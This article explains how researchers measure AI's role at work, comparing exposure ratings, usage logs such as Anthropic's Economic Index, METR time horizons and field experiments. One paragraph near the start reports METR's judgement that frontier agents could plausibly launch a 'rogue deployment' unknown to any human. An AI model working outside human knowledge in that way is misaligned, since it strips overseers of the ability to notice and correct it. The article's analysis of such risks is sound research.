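# Measuring what AI does alone and what it does with human help

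## What it means to assist with a task and to complete it alone

Researchers measure how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) can do in several ways. Some rate how much AI could speed up job tasks, some analyse records of real use, some give an AI a task to finish alone, and some time people working with and without AI. The results differ widely. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could greatly speed up between 47 and 56% of all worker tasks in the United States. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, timed open-source software developers in late 2025, the new recruits to its experiment took only about 4% less time with AI than without it, and the uncertainty range included no effect. Yet METR also estimated that Claude Opus 4.5,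 a model from the same period, had an even chance of completing software tasks on its own that take a person nearly five hours.

These figures are consistent because they describe different ways of combining human and AI work. Breaking a task into its parts shows how these ways differ.

### The parts of a task

Someone has to choose a task, specify what a good result looks like, make decisions along the way, check the result and fix any errors. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. The accountant tells Claude, Anthropic's AI model, exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and later catches the unusual case that the script gets wrong at the month-end close. The accountant specifies and checks the work, Claude makes the technical decisions, and either of them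 could fix the error.

That division of labour seems typical of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for instance by editing files or running programs.) Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The exact shares depend on what the model counts as a decision, but a gap that wide would probably remain if decisions were counted differently.

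AI *assists* with a task when it contributes to the work while a person steers, checks or repairs it. It achieves *autonomous completion* when it takes the task from instruction to usable result without human help. A person can still choose and specify the task. For example, an AI that turns one written request into a working script has completed that task alone, even though a person had the idea. An *intervention* is a correction, decision or repair that a person makes while the AI is doing the task, and it turns autonomous completion into assistance.

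Whether an AI completes a task alone or assists with it depends largely on how the task is defined. An agent may well write a script alone, but if the task is to close the books for the month and an accountant has to find a mistake in the script, the same work counts as assistance.

Whether a result is "usable" also depends on the *success standard*, the test it must pass to count as done. The choice of standard can affect the measured success rate more than any other factor. Among Claude Code sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task, Anthropic's classifier judged that 77% ended in at least partial success. Only 15% of the same sessions reached "verified success", which required both a verdict of full success and evidence for it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

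Forecasters of AI risk, whether they worry about automated AI research, loss of control or misuse, care whether an AI assists with a task or completes it alone. A person who must approve or repair the work limits how much the AI gets done and has a chance to notice what it is doing. Both safeguards are lost when the AI works alone. For example, after studying the most capable internal models at four AI companies, METR judged it plausible in its *Progress Report* (2026) that such agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work on their own without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so.

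### Ability, freedom and help

People often use "autonomous AI" without distinguishing what an AI can do unaided, how much freedom its user gives it, and how much it helps. Research papers also define autonomy in different ways. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's autonomy as its performance frontier across tasks of increasing complexity, which is a measure of ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without user involvement, which is a measure of freedom. The same agent could score high on one measure and low on the other.

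The January report of the Economic Index, a series in which Anthropic (2026) tracks how people use Claude, also distinguishes between two similar terms, automation and AI autonomy. It classes a request to translate a paragraph into French as highly automated, because the user hands the job over with little back-and-forth, but as low in AI autonomy, because Claude has little to decide.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. It cites METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 alongside data on Claude Code in daily use. The median turn, the stretch of work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. As Anthropic warns, these numbers are not directly comparable with METR's estimate, which is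 the time a person would need for the task rather than the time the agent ran, and agents usually work faster than people. The trend supports the inference better. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns nearly doubled in length, rising smoothly with no jumps when new models came out. This is roughly what one would expect if users were gradually placing more trust in systems that could already work more autonomously, although users may also have brought more ambitious projects.

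*Uplift* is the technical term for the change in a person's speed, output or success caused by having AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use the word mainly for gains in ability that create or amplify a risk, such as help with biological weapons, while productivity researchers use it without implying risk. Both groups compare people who have AI with people who don't.

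High ability does not guarantee large uplift. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce the computations behind scientific papers, lists some reasons. The benchmark may cover a narrower range of tasks than real work does, an agent's failures may take a person longer to sort out than a colleague's would, and an agent may be slow to respond when somebody redirects it. Uplift also doesn't require much ability to work alone. For example, a tool that only suggests the next line of code can save a programmer time even though it never finishes a job.

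### Freedom as a design choice

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. Feng and colleagues' scheme is a similar scale, but it names each level after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's ability, they imagine one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same, and every time they ask it to help them understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

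- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and completes lines of code.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they share out the work. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over at any moment.
- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice, for instance on which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment and request changes but cannot take the controls.
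- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent comes back only when something blocks it or needs a signature, such as a login page or the format of the final report.
- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

The agent is equally capable at all five levels, so only the developer's decision separates them. Usage data are consistent with this. In June Anthropic (2026) compared people's work in Claude Code with their work in its chat and office products, and rated how much was left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Among sessions that produced a blog post, the median had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions also tended to run on stronger models, but among sessions using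 Anthropic's Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Some of that gap may arise because people who open a coding agent are already keener to delegate.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that links autonomy to capability, with higher levels of autonomy becoming attainable as AI grows more capable and more general. Capability and autonomy can still be treated separately, because ability limits how much freedom it is sensible to grant, but somebody has to choose how much to grant within that limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one score for its inherent technical capability and another for the autonomy its operators allow it, and the first score informs the second without determining it.

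Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen pass mark, a person joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions, then giving advice, then sharing the work, until the agent passes. The agent's level is the one with the least human involvement at which it passes. This test seems useful, but it again measures ability, this time by how much human help the agent needs to pass. If a developer sets an agent to level 5 and it fails half its tasks, it is still a level 5 agent by design, though it has autonomously completed only the other half.

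### Four ways of measuring

Most of the evidence on AI at work comes from four methods, which differ in who does the work and what researchers count as success.

*Exposure* is a rating of whether AI could substantially speed up a job task, made without observing anyone do the task. In Eloundou and colleagues' version, human annotators and the model GPT-4 read task descriptions and sorted the tasks into groups: those with little or no time to save, those where a language model alone could at least halve the time a person takes at equal quality, and those where it could do so with additional software. The rating doesn't distinguish between AI that supports a worker and AI that replaces one.

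*Usage records* are logs of real conversations and agent sessions, analysed in aggregate. Anthropic sorts conversations into *automation*, where the user hands the task to Claude, and *augmentation*, where the user works on the task with it, learns from it or asks it to check something.

An AI's *time horizon* is how long a task takes a person when the AI is predicted to succeed at tasks of that length at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first timed skilled people on the tasks to get a *human baseline*, the time such a person needs, and then ran AI agents on the same tasks without human help.

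Field experiments measure uplift on real work. In METR's experiment, developers listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

| Method | Question | Who does the work | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratings | Could AI at least halve the time a person needs? | Nobody; raters read a description | The rater expects the saving at equal quality |
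| Usage records | How do people share real work with AI? | A person and an AI, in a mix the person chooses | A model reads the transcript and judges the task done |
| Time-horizon benchmarks | How long, in human time, are the tasks AI completes alone? | An agent; people do the tasks separately to set the baseline | The result passes an automatic check |
| Field experiments | How much does AI change the time people take? | A person, with AI allowed or forbidden at random | The person considers the task finished; the outcome is the time spent |

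### One bug, four results

Suppose an online shop's software sometimes charges customers twice, and a competent developer needs two hours to find and fix the fault without AI.

A rater reads the description, estimates that a language model could cut the two hours to one, and marks the task as exposed. A developer at the shop pastes the error message into a chat window, tries the suggested fix, reports that it fails on refunds, and asks for another. The logs show a back-and-forth conversation, which Anthropic would label augmentation. An evaluator gives the bug to an agent six times without help, and the agent's fix passes the tests in three runs. In a field experiment covering many bugs of this kind, developers with AI take 108 minutes on average and those without it take 120, a saving of 10%.

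The widest gap is between the rater's 50% and the experiment's 10%. But the rater estimated how much time AI could save, while the experimenters timed developers using it. An average of 108 minutes might consist of 15 spent describing the fault, 30 exchanging proposals with the model, 35 reading and testing its code, and 28 repairing it. In this example, the AI produced most of the fix, and the developer spent most of the time on the rest of the task. Eloundou and colleagues guessed that real savings would fall short of their estimates, which is partly why they set the threshold as high as one half.

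The agent's three successes out of six fit with this too. A developer who hands the bug over cannot know in advance whether the result will be good and so must check every one, and whether the handover saves time depends on how long the checking and repairs take. The even split on this bug need not hold for other two-hour bugs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, as the agent did on the double-charging bug.

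The log records how one developer chose to work. The developer may have distrusted the agent, never thought of handing over the whole job, or just had a chat window open. The log would look the same even if the agent could have fixed the bug alone every time.

Any of the four results could also change without the others changing. If a better agent fixed the bug in all six runs, the saving might stay at 10% as long as developers kept reading every line before accepting it. If they read less closely, the saving could grow a good deal with the same agent, but they would miss more faults.

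## Ratings of which job tasks AI could speed up

A researcher can rate a task from a written description alone, so exposure ratings cover far more of the economy than experiments or benchmarks do. The most widely used ratings come from the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. Economists still build on them. For example, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's 2023 ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models, but cautions that the score is "not a record of workers completing tasks with AI".

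### How the rubric works

The task descriptions come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. The version Eloundou and colleagues used contains 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader activities that several occupations can share. For instance, a casino cashier who cashes cheques and an online merchant who emails order confirmations both "execute sales or other financial transactions".

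Raters imagine a worker of average skill who has OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model takes in and produces only text, handles up to 2,000 words of context, and knows nothing about the past year unless the worker supplies it. The raters then label each task according to whether AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality:

- **E0, no exposure.** It could not. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction also belong here.
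- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone could, through an interface such as ChatGPT. Examples are translating a text, summarising a document of medium length and writing code.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** The model alone might not, but raters can easily imagine software built on it that would, such as a tool that searches a company's own records.

A separate label, E3, marks tasks that need image capabilities, but the analysis merges it with E2. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work "would not notice or care about" the AI's help.

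The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models, and they mostly labelled the broader activities. An early version of GPT-4 labelled every task, using a prompt that the researchers had adjusted so that its labels agreed better with a sample of the researchers' own.

People gave the label E1 to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 gave it to 14%, but they often chose different tasks. They agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases, while two raters who assigned the label at random at those rates would agree in about 75%. The correlation between their E1 labels was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 were counted together, so people and GPT-4 agreed much more on whether AI could help at all than on whether a chatbot would be enough.

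### From labels to scores

Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into three scores for each occupation. Alpha is the share of tasks labelled E1. Beta, their preferred score, is alpha plus half the share labelled E2, because E2 tasks need further investment before anyone saves time. Zeta is alpha plus the whole E2 share, which gives an upper bound.

A hypothetical events coordinator at a museum has ten tasks. Three are E1: writing invitations, drafting press notices and summarising visitors' comments. Four are E2: searching old contracts, checking suppliers' current prices, matching bookings with the museum's calendar and compiling budget reports from internal records. The other three are E0: setting up rooms, greeting guests and supervising caterers.

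O\*NET also marks tasks as core or supplemental, and some of the paper's results count core tasks double. If all three E1 tasks, one E2 task and two E0 tasks are core, the total weight is 16 instead of 10.

| Score | Formula | All tasks equal | Core tasks count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 6/16 = 0.38 |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | (3 + 2)/10 = 0.50 | (6 + 2.5)/16 = 0.53 |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 11/16 = 0.69 |

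The weight of one half on E2 matters far more than the weighting of core tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) kept GPT-4's 2023 labels, varied only that weight, and counted the US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit for E2, 36.2 million with the usual half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They point out that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much credit to give today for software that nobody has built yet.

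The headline results of 2023 also depended heavily on such software. On the beta score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. According to the human raters, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the language model alone, but up to 49% could have at least half exposed when added software was included. The *Science* version by Eloundou and colleagues reports a similar increase, from 1.8% of jobs to just over 46%. Translators and survey researchers were near the top of the human ratings, while 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks.

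These figures are out of date because several of the 2023 examples of added software, such as looking up recent facts on the internet or summarising long documents, are now ordinary features of chatbots.

### What halving the time leaves for the person

A task can get the highest score while a person still does half the work. Suppose that each of the coordinator's ten tasks takes four hours of a 40-hour week. If AI exactly halves the time for the three E1 tasks, they take six hours instead of twelve, and the coordinator still works 34 hours. If somebody also builds the software for the four E2 tasks, the week shrinks to 26 hours. Zeta is 0.70, but the coordinator saves only 35% of the week. The saving could be larger, since one half is the minimum reduction, but the score would be the same.

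The rubric includes an allergist's task of prescribing medication as an example and labels it E2, because a model could suggest diagnoses and write out prescriptions and case notes. The explanation adds that a human must still make the final decision, so the model would be assisting with the task.

Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than assistance. Eloundou and colleagues checked their labelling and found that the 50% threshold corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core part of a task or nearly all of it. But this check also relied on judgements about task descriptions, and an AI that does the core of a task may still leave the checking and repairs to a person.

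Later papers often blur the distinction. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes the 2023 raters as judging whether a language model could complete tasks as well as an average worker in half the time. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research group Cohere Labs, first correctly defines exposure as the share of tasks that AI can assist with, but later says the scores were designed to answer whether GPT-4 can "perform economically valuable tasks". The rubric is about a worker with access to the model, and it doesn't specify how much of the task the worker still does.

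Steele and Cruz describe a separate automation rating from the *Science* version that is not in the 2023 paper. GPT-4 scored how fully a language model could automate each task, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely) in steps of 0.25. The average across occupations was 0.32. Across individual tasks, the scores had a correlation of about 0.94 with beta.

A match this close is a little suspicious, because the gap between a beta of 0.5 and a beta of 1 depends on whether a task needs extra software, which has no obvious connection with how much of the task a person still does. The tasks that suit a chatbot may be the ones that AI can finish, or GPT-4 may have based both scores on one general judgment of how well each task suits a language model. Either way, the automation score is a prediction, since nobody gave the tasks to an AI to complete.

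Newer scales are finer than a single threshold. The rubric in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses five bands, from a saving of at most 10% to one of more than 75%. This avoids treating a 45% saving as no exposure and a 55% saving as full exposure. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) addresses autonomy more directly. At its level 1, "assistive contact only", technology helps but people still put in about as much labour on the core of the task. At level 2, a meaningful share of that core can move away from people, although they remain central. At level 3, a large share can. Raters using this scale at least have to consider assistance and replacement separately.

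### What happens when other models do the rating

If GPT-4's ratings are a stable measurement, another capable model given the same instructions should produce similar ones. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested this by having three frontier models apply the 2023 rubric to the same tasks. Lund and colleagues identify the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across the models, and agreement between raters fell as low as 57%.

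*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor column by a co-author of the replication, includes GPT-4 in the comparison. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across the four models, also a factor of 3.6. The lower figure is close to GPT-4's original results, so much of the spread is probably due to differences between the 2023 GPT-4 ratings and those from later models.

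Some of that increase might reflect real progress in AI. The rubric refers to OpenAI's "most powerful" model, so ratings from 2025 may be based on a better model, even though the rubric limits the input to 2,000 words. But progress can't easily explain disagreement between models of about the same age. The Financial Times article *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%.

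GPT-4's ratings already showed signs of instability in 2023. When Eloundou and colleagues changed the prompt slightly, its labels matched the first set for only 76% of tasks, and the average occupation's score fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

The choice of rater also changes conclusions about the economy. Yin and colleagues used the ratings in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes in outcomes over time between more and less exposed groups. In individual data, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold with the rater. In county data, the estimate went from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant. According to the Financial Times, the original scores imply that AI slightly reduced employment, while Gemini's imply that it slightly raised it. The positive county estimate is indistinguishable from zero, so the replication gives little reason to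 think that AI creates jobs, but it does show that a finding of job losses can depend on which model did the rating.

Purely random errors in the ratings would usually pull such an estimate towards zero without reversing it. Yin and colleagues classify the rating errors as "non-classical", meaning they are not just random noise, and such errors can push an estimate in either direction. Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisory roles and occupations that mix mental and physical work. Averaging over many occupations would not necessarily remove such a pattern.

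In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the replication team also calls the method itself "circular", because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. When a new model gives higher scores, researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether AI can help with more tasks or the new model just tends to give higher ratings. If a model is wrong about what it can do, its ratings will contain the same error.

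This objection applies most strongly to studies that use a single model and no outside check. The 2023 paper had human ratings and presented them as its primary results. But the raters knew more about language models than about the jobs, and mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to, so their ratings are a weak check on GPT-4's. The replication recommends that studies report results from several models. That would reveal disagreement, but if all the models overestimate AI in the same way, their agreement will be misleading.

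### Ratings that draw on evidence

Another way to address the problem is to give the rating model evidence about what AI can do. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used a collection of about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. For each task, the system searched the collection and gave a language model up to six relevant passages, along with facts about the occupation, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. The model split the task into smaller parts, rated each part and then chose an overall label. The rubric described a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use office software, but it kept the 50% threshold.

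Evidence made the labels steadier. Raising a model's randomness setting from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels when the model had no evidence, but fewer than 1.6% when it did.

The researchers then took tasks on which the two methods disagreed and asked judges which label was better. They report in the abstract that both AI judges and people preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. The figure for people is slightly lower in the detailed results, where a majority of five annotators chose that label in 70.1% of 200 cases and the other label in 24.3%. The annotators saw only the labels, so persuasive explanations could not sway them. But they were the researchers themselves and members of their group, and they agreed with one another only moderately. The AI judges did see the explanations, and may have favoured the ones that cited sources. These preferences suggest that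 evidence makes ratings more plausible, but they do not show that the ratings are correct.

The same team's November study is a harder test. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate every task with and without added context, again made up of retrieved passages, facts about the occupation and instructions for breaking the task down. The context lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31 and cut the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million.

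But the context did not clearly make the models better at ranking tasks. The researchers took pairs of tasks, one that people were using Claude for and one with no recorded use, and checked how often the first had the higher score, counting ties as half. The rate was 81% without context and 80% with it, compared with 77% for GPT-4's 2023 ratings. Most of the improvement since 2023 seems to come from using seven newer models and a newer rubric. Part of it comes from averaging, which gives scores many possible values, while GPT-4's scores have only three.

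The team ran more preference comparisons while developing the new ratings but did not count them as evidence because the sets of tasks were hand-picked, which seems right. Recorded use is also an imperfect measure, since people may not use Claude for a task that it could speed up. The evidence only partly resolves the concern about circularity, because interpreting the passages still depends on a language model.

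The new ratings changed a lot for some occupations. In a version that also weighted the seven models by how well they fitted recorded Claude use, the rating for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the rating for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The label now depended on the part of a task that takes up most of the time, so AI help with a minor part no longer made the whole task count as exposed.

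### What a rating can locate

Other exposure indices differ even more, partly because they measure different things. Steele and Cruz compare several. A 2017 index by Frey and Osborne estimates the probability that a whole job can be automated, and averages 0.50. Webb's 2020 index measures overlap between job tasks and the titles of AI patents. A recent Anthropic measure, "observed exposure", combines the 2023 ratings with usage logs and averages 0.08. These averages aren't on a common scale, but the rankings also differ. Lund and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues that found only weak correlations between the scores, some negative. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five did much better.

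Lund and colleagues also criticise analysts for reusing the 2023 scores long after the technology has changed, and in countries whose jobs differ from the American ones in O\*NET. Their criticism that the scores treat each task separately bears directly on autonomy, because real work often runs in sequences, where one step supplies the material for the next. An occupation with ten exposed tasks would get the same score whether a person had to step in at each one or an AI could carry out all ten in sequence alone. The original study began at OpenAI, whose *The AI jobs transition framework* now calls exposure alone "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs face disruption soon.

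Ratings show roughly where AI might matter. In the November study, Mouchel and colleagues compared ratings with a separate classification of tasks as physical or non-physical. GPT-4's 2023 scores ranked a non-physical task above a physical one about 82% of the time, and the newer ratings did so 87 to 92% of the time. The 2023 scores were much less useful for finer distinctions. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated E1 or E2, the scores ranked a task with recorded Claude use above one without it only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

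A rating cannot show whether AI can finish a task alone. The 2023 rubric's worked examples include applying theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology, a task for computer and information research scientists. The rubric labels this task E1 on the grounds that a model can learn theory during training and that the relevant principles fit into a text prompt. A chatbot could plausibly have saved these scientists time in 2023. But if E1 meant autonomous completion, the label would imply that a chatbot could already do that part of computer science research without human help.

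## Records of how people use AI

Usage records can show which tasks people use AI for, how they divide the work with it, and whether they seemed satisfied with the result. Researchers have studied logs from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude. Anthropic's Economic Index is especially relevant to autonomy because it classifies how much of each task the user left to the model.

### From conversations to statistics

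For its January 2026 report, Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and a million records from its API, the interface through which businesses and developers build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from the same week in November 2025. A Claude.ai conversation can have many turns, but an API record has only one prompt and one response, because Anthropic cannot link separate API requests. Some of these pairs come from the middle of a longer job.

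Claude then answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript, and Anthropic publishes only aggregates. The system also matches each conversation to a job task in O\*NET, the database behind the exposure ratings. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes the matching method. Software represents the conversation and every task description as points in the same mathematical space, then picks the task nearest to the conversation.

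Matching conversations to work tasks can produce errors. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, who compared chat logs with workers' answers to a survey. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to the task "edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers have jobs that include it. The most common 5% of tasks made up 57% of AI use in the chat data, but only 19% in the survey. Logs therefore probably exaggerate how concentrated AI use is. Anthropic's finding that ten tasks accounted for 24% of Claude.ai conversations may partly reflect the same problem.

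Claude also sorts each conversation into one of five patterns. The first two count as automation and the other three as augmentation.

- Directive: the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user hands over the task but responds to the result, for instance by asking for an edited email to sound more casual.
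- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on the task together over several rounds.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks for feedback on their own work.

Some of what Anthropic classifies as automation is really assistance, because the user intervenes, for example by asking for a more casual email. The directive pattern, in which the user delegates a task with minimal interaction, is the closest match to AI completing a task alone.

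### How the split has changed

| Sample | Claude.ai, augmentation | Claude.ai, automation | Claude.ai, directive only | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | – |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% | – | – |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | slightly higher | – | – | sharply lower |

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai, but by November it had fallen behind again. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to collaborate more, and it still sees an underlying trend towards automation. The evidence for that trend is thin, because automation rose by only four percentage points between January and November, and Anthropic switched to a newer model for the November classification. Anthropic expects such switches to have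 modest effects, but even a modest effect could explain a four-point rise.

API use is far more automated, which is unsurprising when a company's software, rather than a person, sends the requests. The data format may widen the measured gap, because a single prompt and response contain less evidence of back-and-forth than a whole conversation.

For February 2026, Anthropic reported that automation "decreased sharply" on the API, without giving a figure in the main text. Some of this decrease may come from how Anthropic counts tasks. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample, and it splits one coding job into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. It is hard to tell from a single request how much of the job a person handed over.

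The June 2026 report moved from one-week samples to continuous sampling and gave no headline split between automation and augmentation. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the index was still dated June.

The automation share fell while Anthropic was releasing stronger models, so the fall does not show that AI had become less able to work alone. During the same period, coding moved from Claude.ai to the API and more casual users arrived. Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might automate more, but in the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions and iterated more than newer users did. Their conversations also succeeded about five percentage points more often, or three to four points more often when Anthropic compared similar tasks and added other controls. These differences could reflect learning, but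 people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data.

### Time, autonomy and success, as judged by Claude

The January report added several measures that relate more directly to autonomy. Claude estimates how long a competent professional would need for the task without AI and how long the person spent on it with AI. It also rates how much decision-making the user left to the model, from 1 to 5, and judges whether the task succeeded.

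| Average | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated time without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Judged successful | 67% | 49% |

API records scored lower on autonomy even though a much larger share of them were automated. Many of the API requests probably resemble the earlier example of translating a paragraph into French.

Anthropic checked its measures by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, which it had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. It used internal and synthetic data for the API. It concluded that the measures were "directionally accurate", so a comparison between two kinds of task is more reliable than any single percentage. When Claude rated success, its answers to a simple question matched the human ratings better than its answers to an elaborate one.

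The success measure is partly circular, like exposure ratings, because Claude is grading its own work. It is better grounded than those ratings because Claude reads an actual piece of work, but Claude sees only the transcript. If a user thanks Claude for a spreadsheet formula and discovers the next day that it gives wrong totals, the conversation will probably still count as a success.

Using time savings alone, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. After allowing for failed tasks, it lowered the estimate to 1.2 points based on Claude.ai data and 1.0 based on API data.

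### Time horizons from real use

Anthropic used estimates of human time and success to calculate something like METR's time horizon from ordinary use. It averaged both within each O\*NET task, plotted success against human time and fitted a straight line. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extend the line to reach 50%, which it did at about 19 hours. METR's benchmark put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of these conversations, at about two hours.

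The 19-hour horizon describes the length of tasks that Claude did with human help, not how long it worked alone. The horizon is this long partly because people split up their work and correct it as they go. Suppose that a ten-hour project consists of five two-hour steps, and that an AI gets each step right 80% of the time. Without help, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. If a user checks each step and asks for one more attempt when it fails, and the second attempt is as good as the first, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole project succeeds 82% of the time. The user's help moves the same model from well below the 50% mark to well above it. Real retries would help less, because a model that fails a step once will often fail it again.

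Users also choose which tasks to bring, which creates a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because the tasks studied differ from those left out. If an AI succeeds at 80% of one kind of ten-hour task and 10% of another, its success rate is 45% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both. But if users have learned which kind the AI does well and bring nine of those tasks for every one of the other kind, its success rate in the logs is 73%.

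Human correction is a less likely explanation for the API figure, because each record has only one response. But developers select tasks that suit automation, and when a record comes from the middle of a session, earlier human help may have improved the response.

As Anthropic notes, selection could also hide progress. If people give a better model harder work, the success rate in the logs might not rise.

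The figures are also sensitive to small errors in Claude's judgement. If the Claude.ai line passes near the averages of 67% success and 3.1 hours, success falls by only about one percentage point per hour of task length. Overestimating success by five points would then lengthen the horizon by roughly five hours. The log-based horizons are reasonable evidence that people get useful results on long tasks with Claude, but little evidence of how long a task Claude could complete unaided.

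### Observed exposure

Usage data can also narrow down the exposure ratings. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) sought to measure which of the tasks a language model could speed up already show automated use at work. Their measure, *observed exposure*, starts with the 2023 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. A task counts as covered if those ratings mark it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Automated use receives full weight and augmentative use half weight. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

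The museum events coordinator from the exposure example has ten tasks of equal length and a beta score of 0.50. Suppose only three of these tasks appear often enough in work use in Claude's logs to count, and people hand the press notices over to Claude but collaborate with it on the invitations and the summaries of visitors' comments. Observed exposure is then (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/10, or 0.20.

The gap is just as wide in the real data. Computer and mathematical occupations score 94% in the 2023 ratings but 33% on observed exposure. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with zero observed exposure.

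A low score can mean that AI is not good enough at a task, but it can also mean that a law or missing software prevents people from using AI for it, that a person would have to check the result, or that nobody has tried. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude to authorise drug refills and send prescription information to pharmacies. The task is fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, and they agree that a language model could speed it up.

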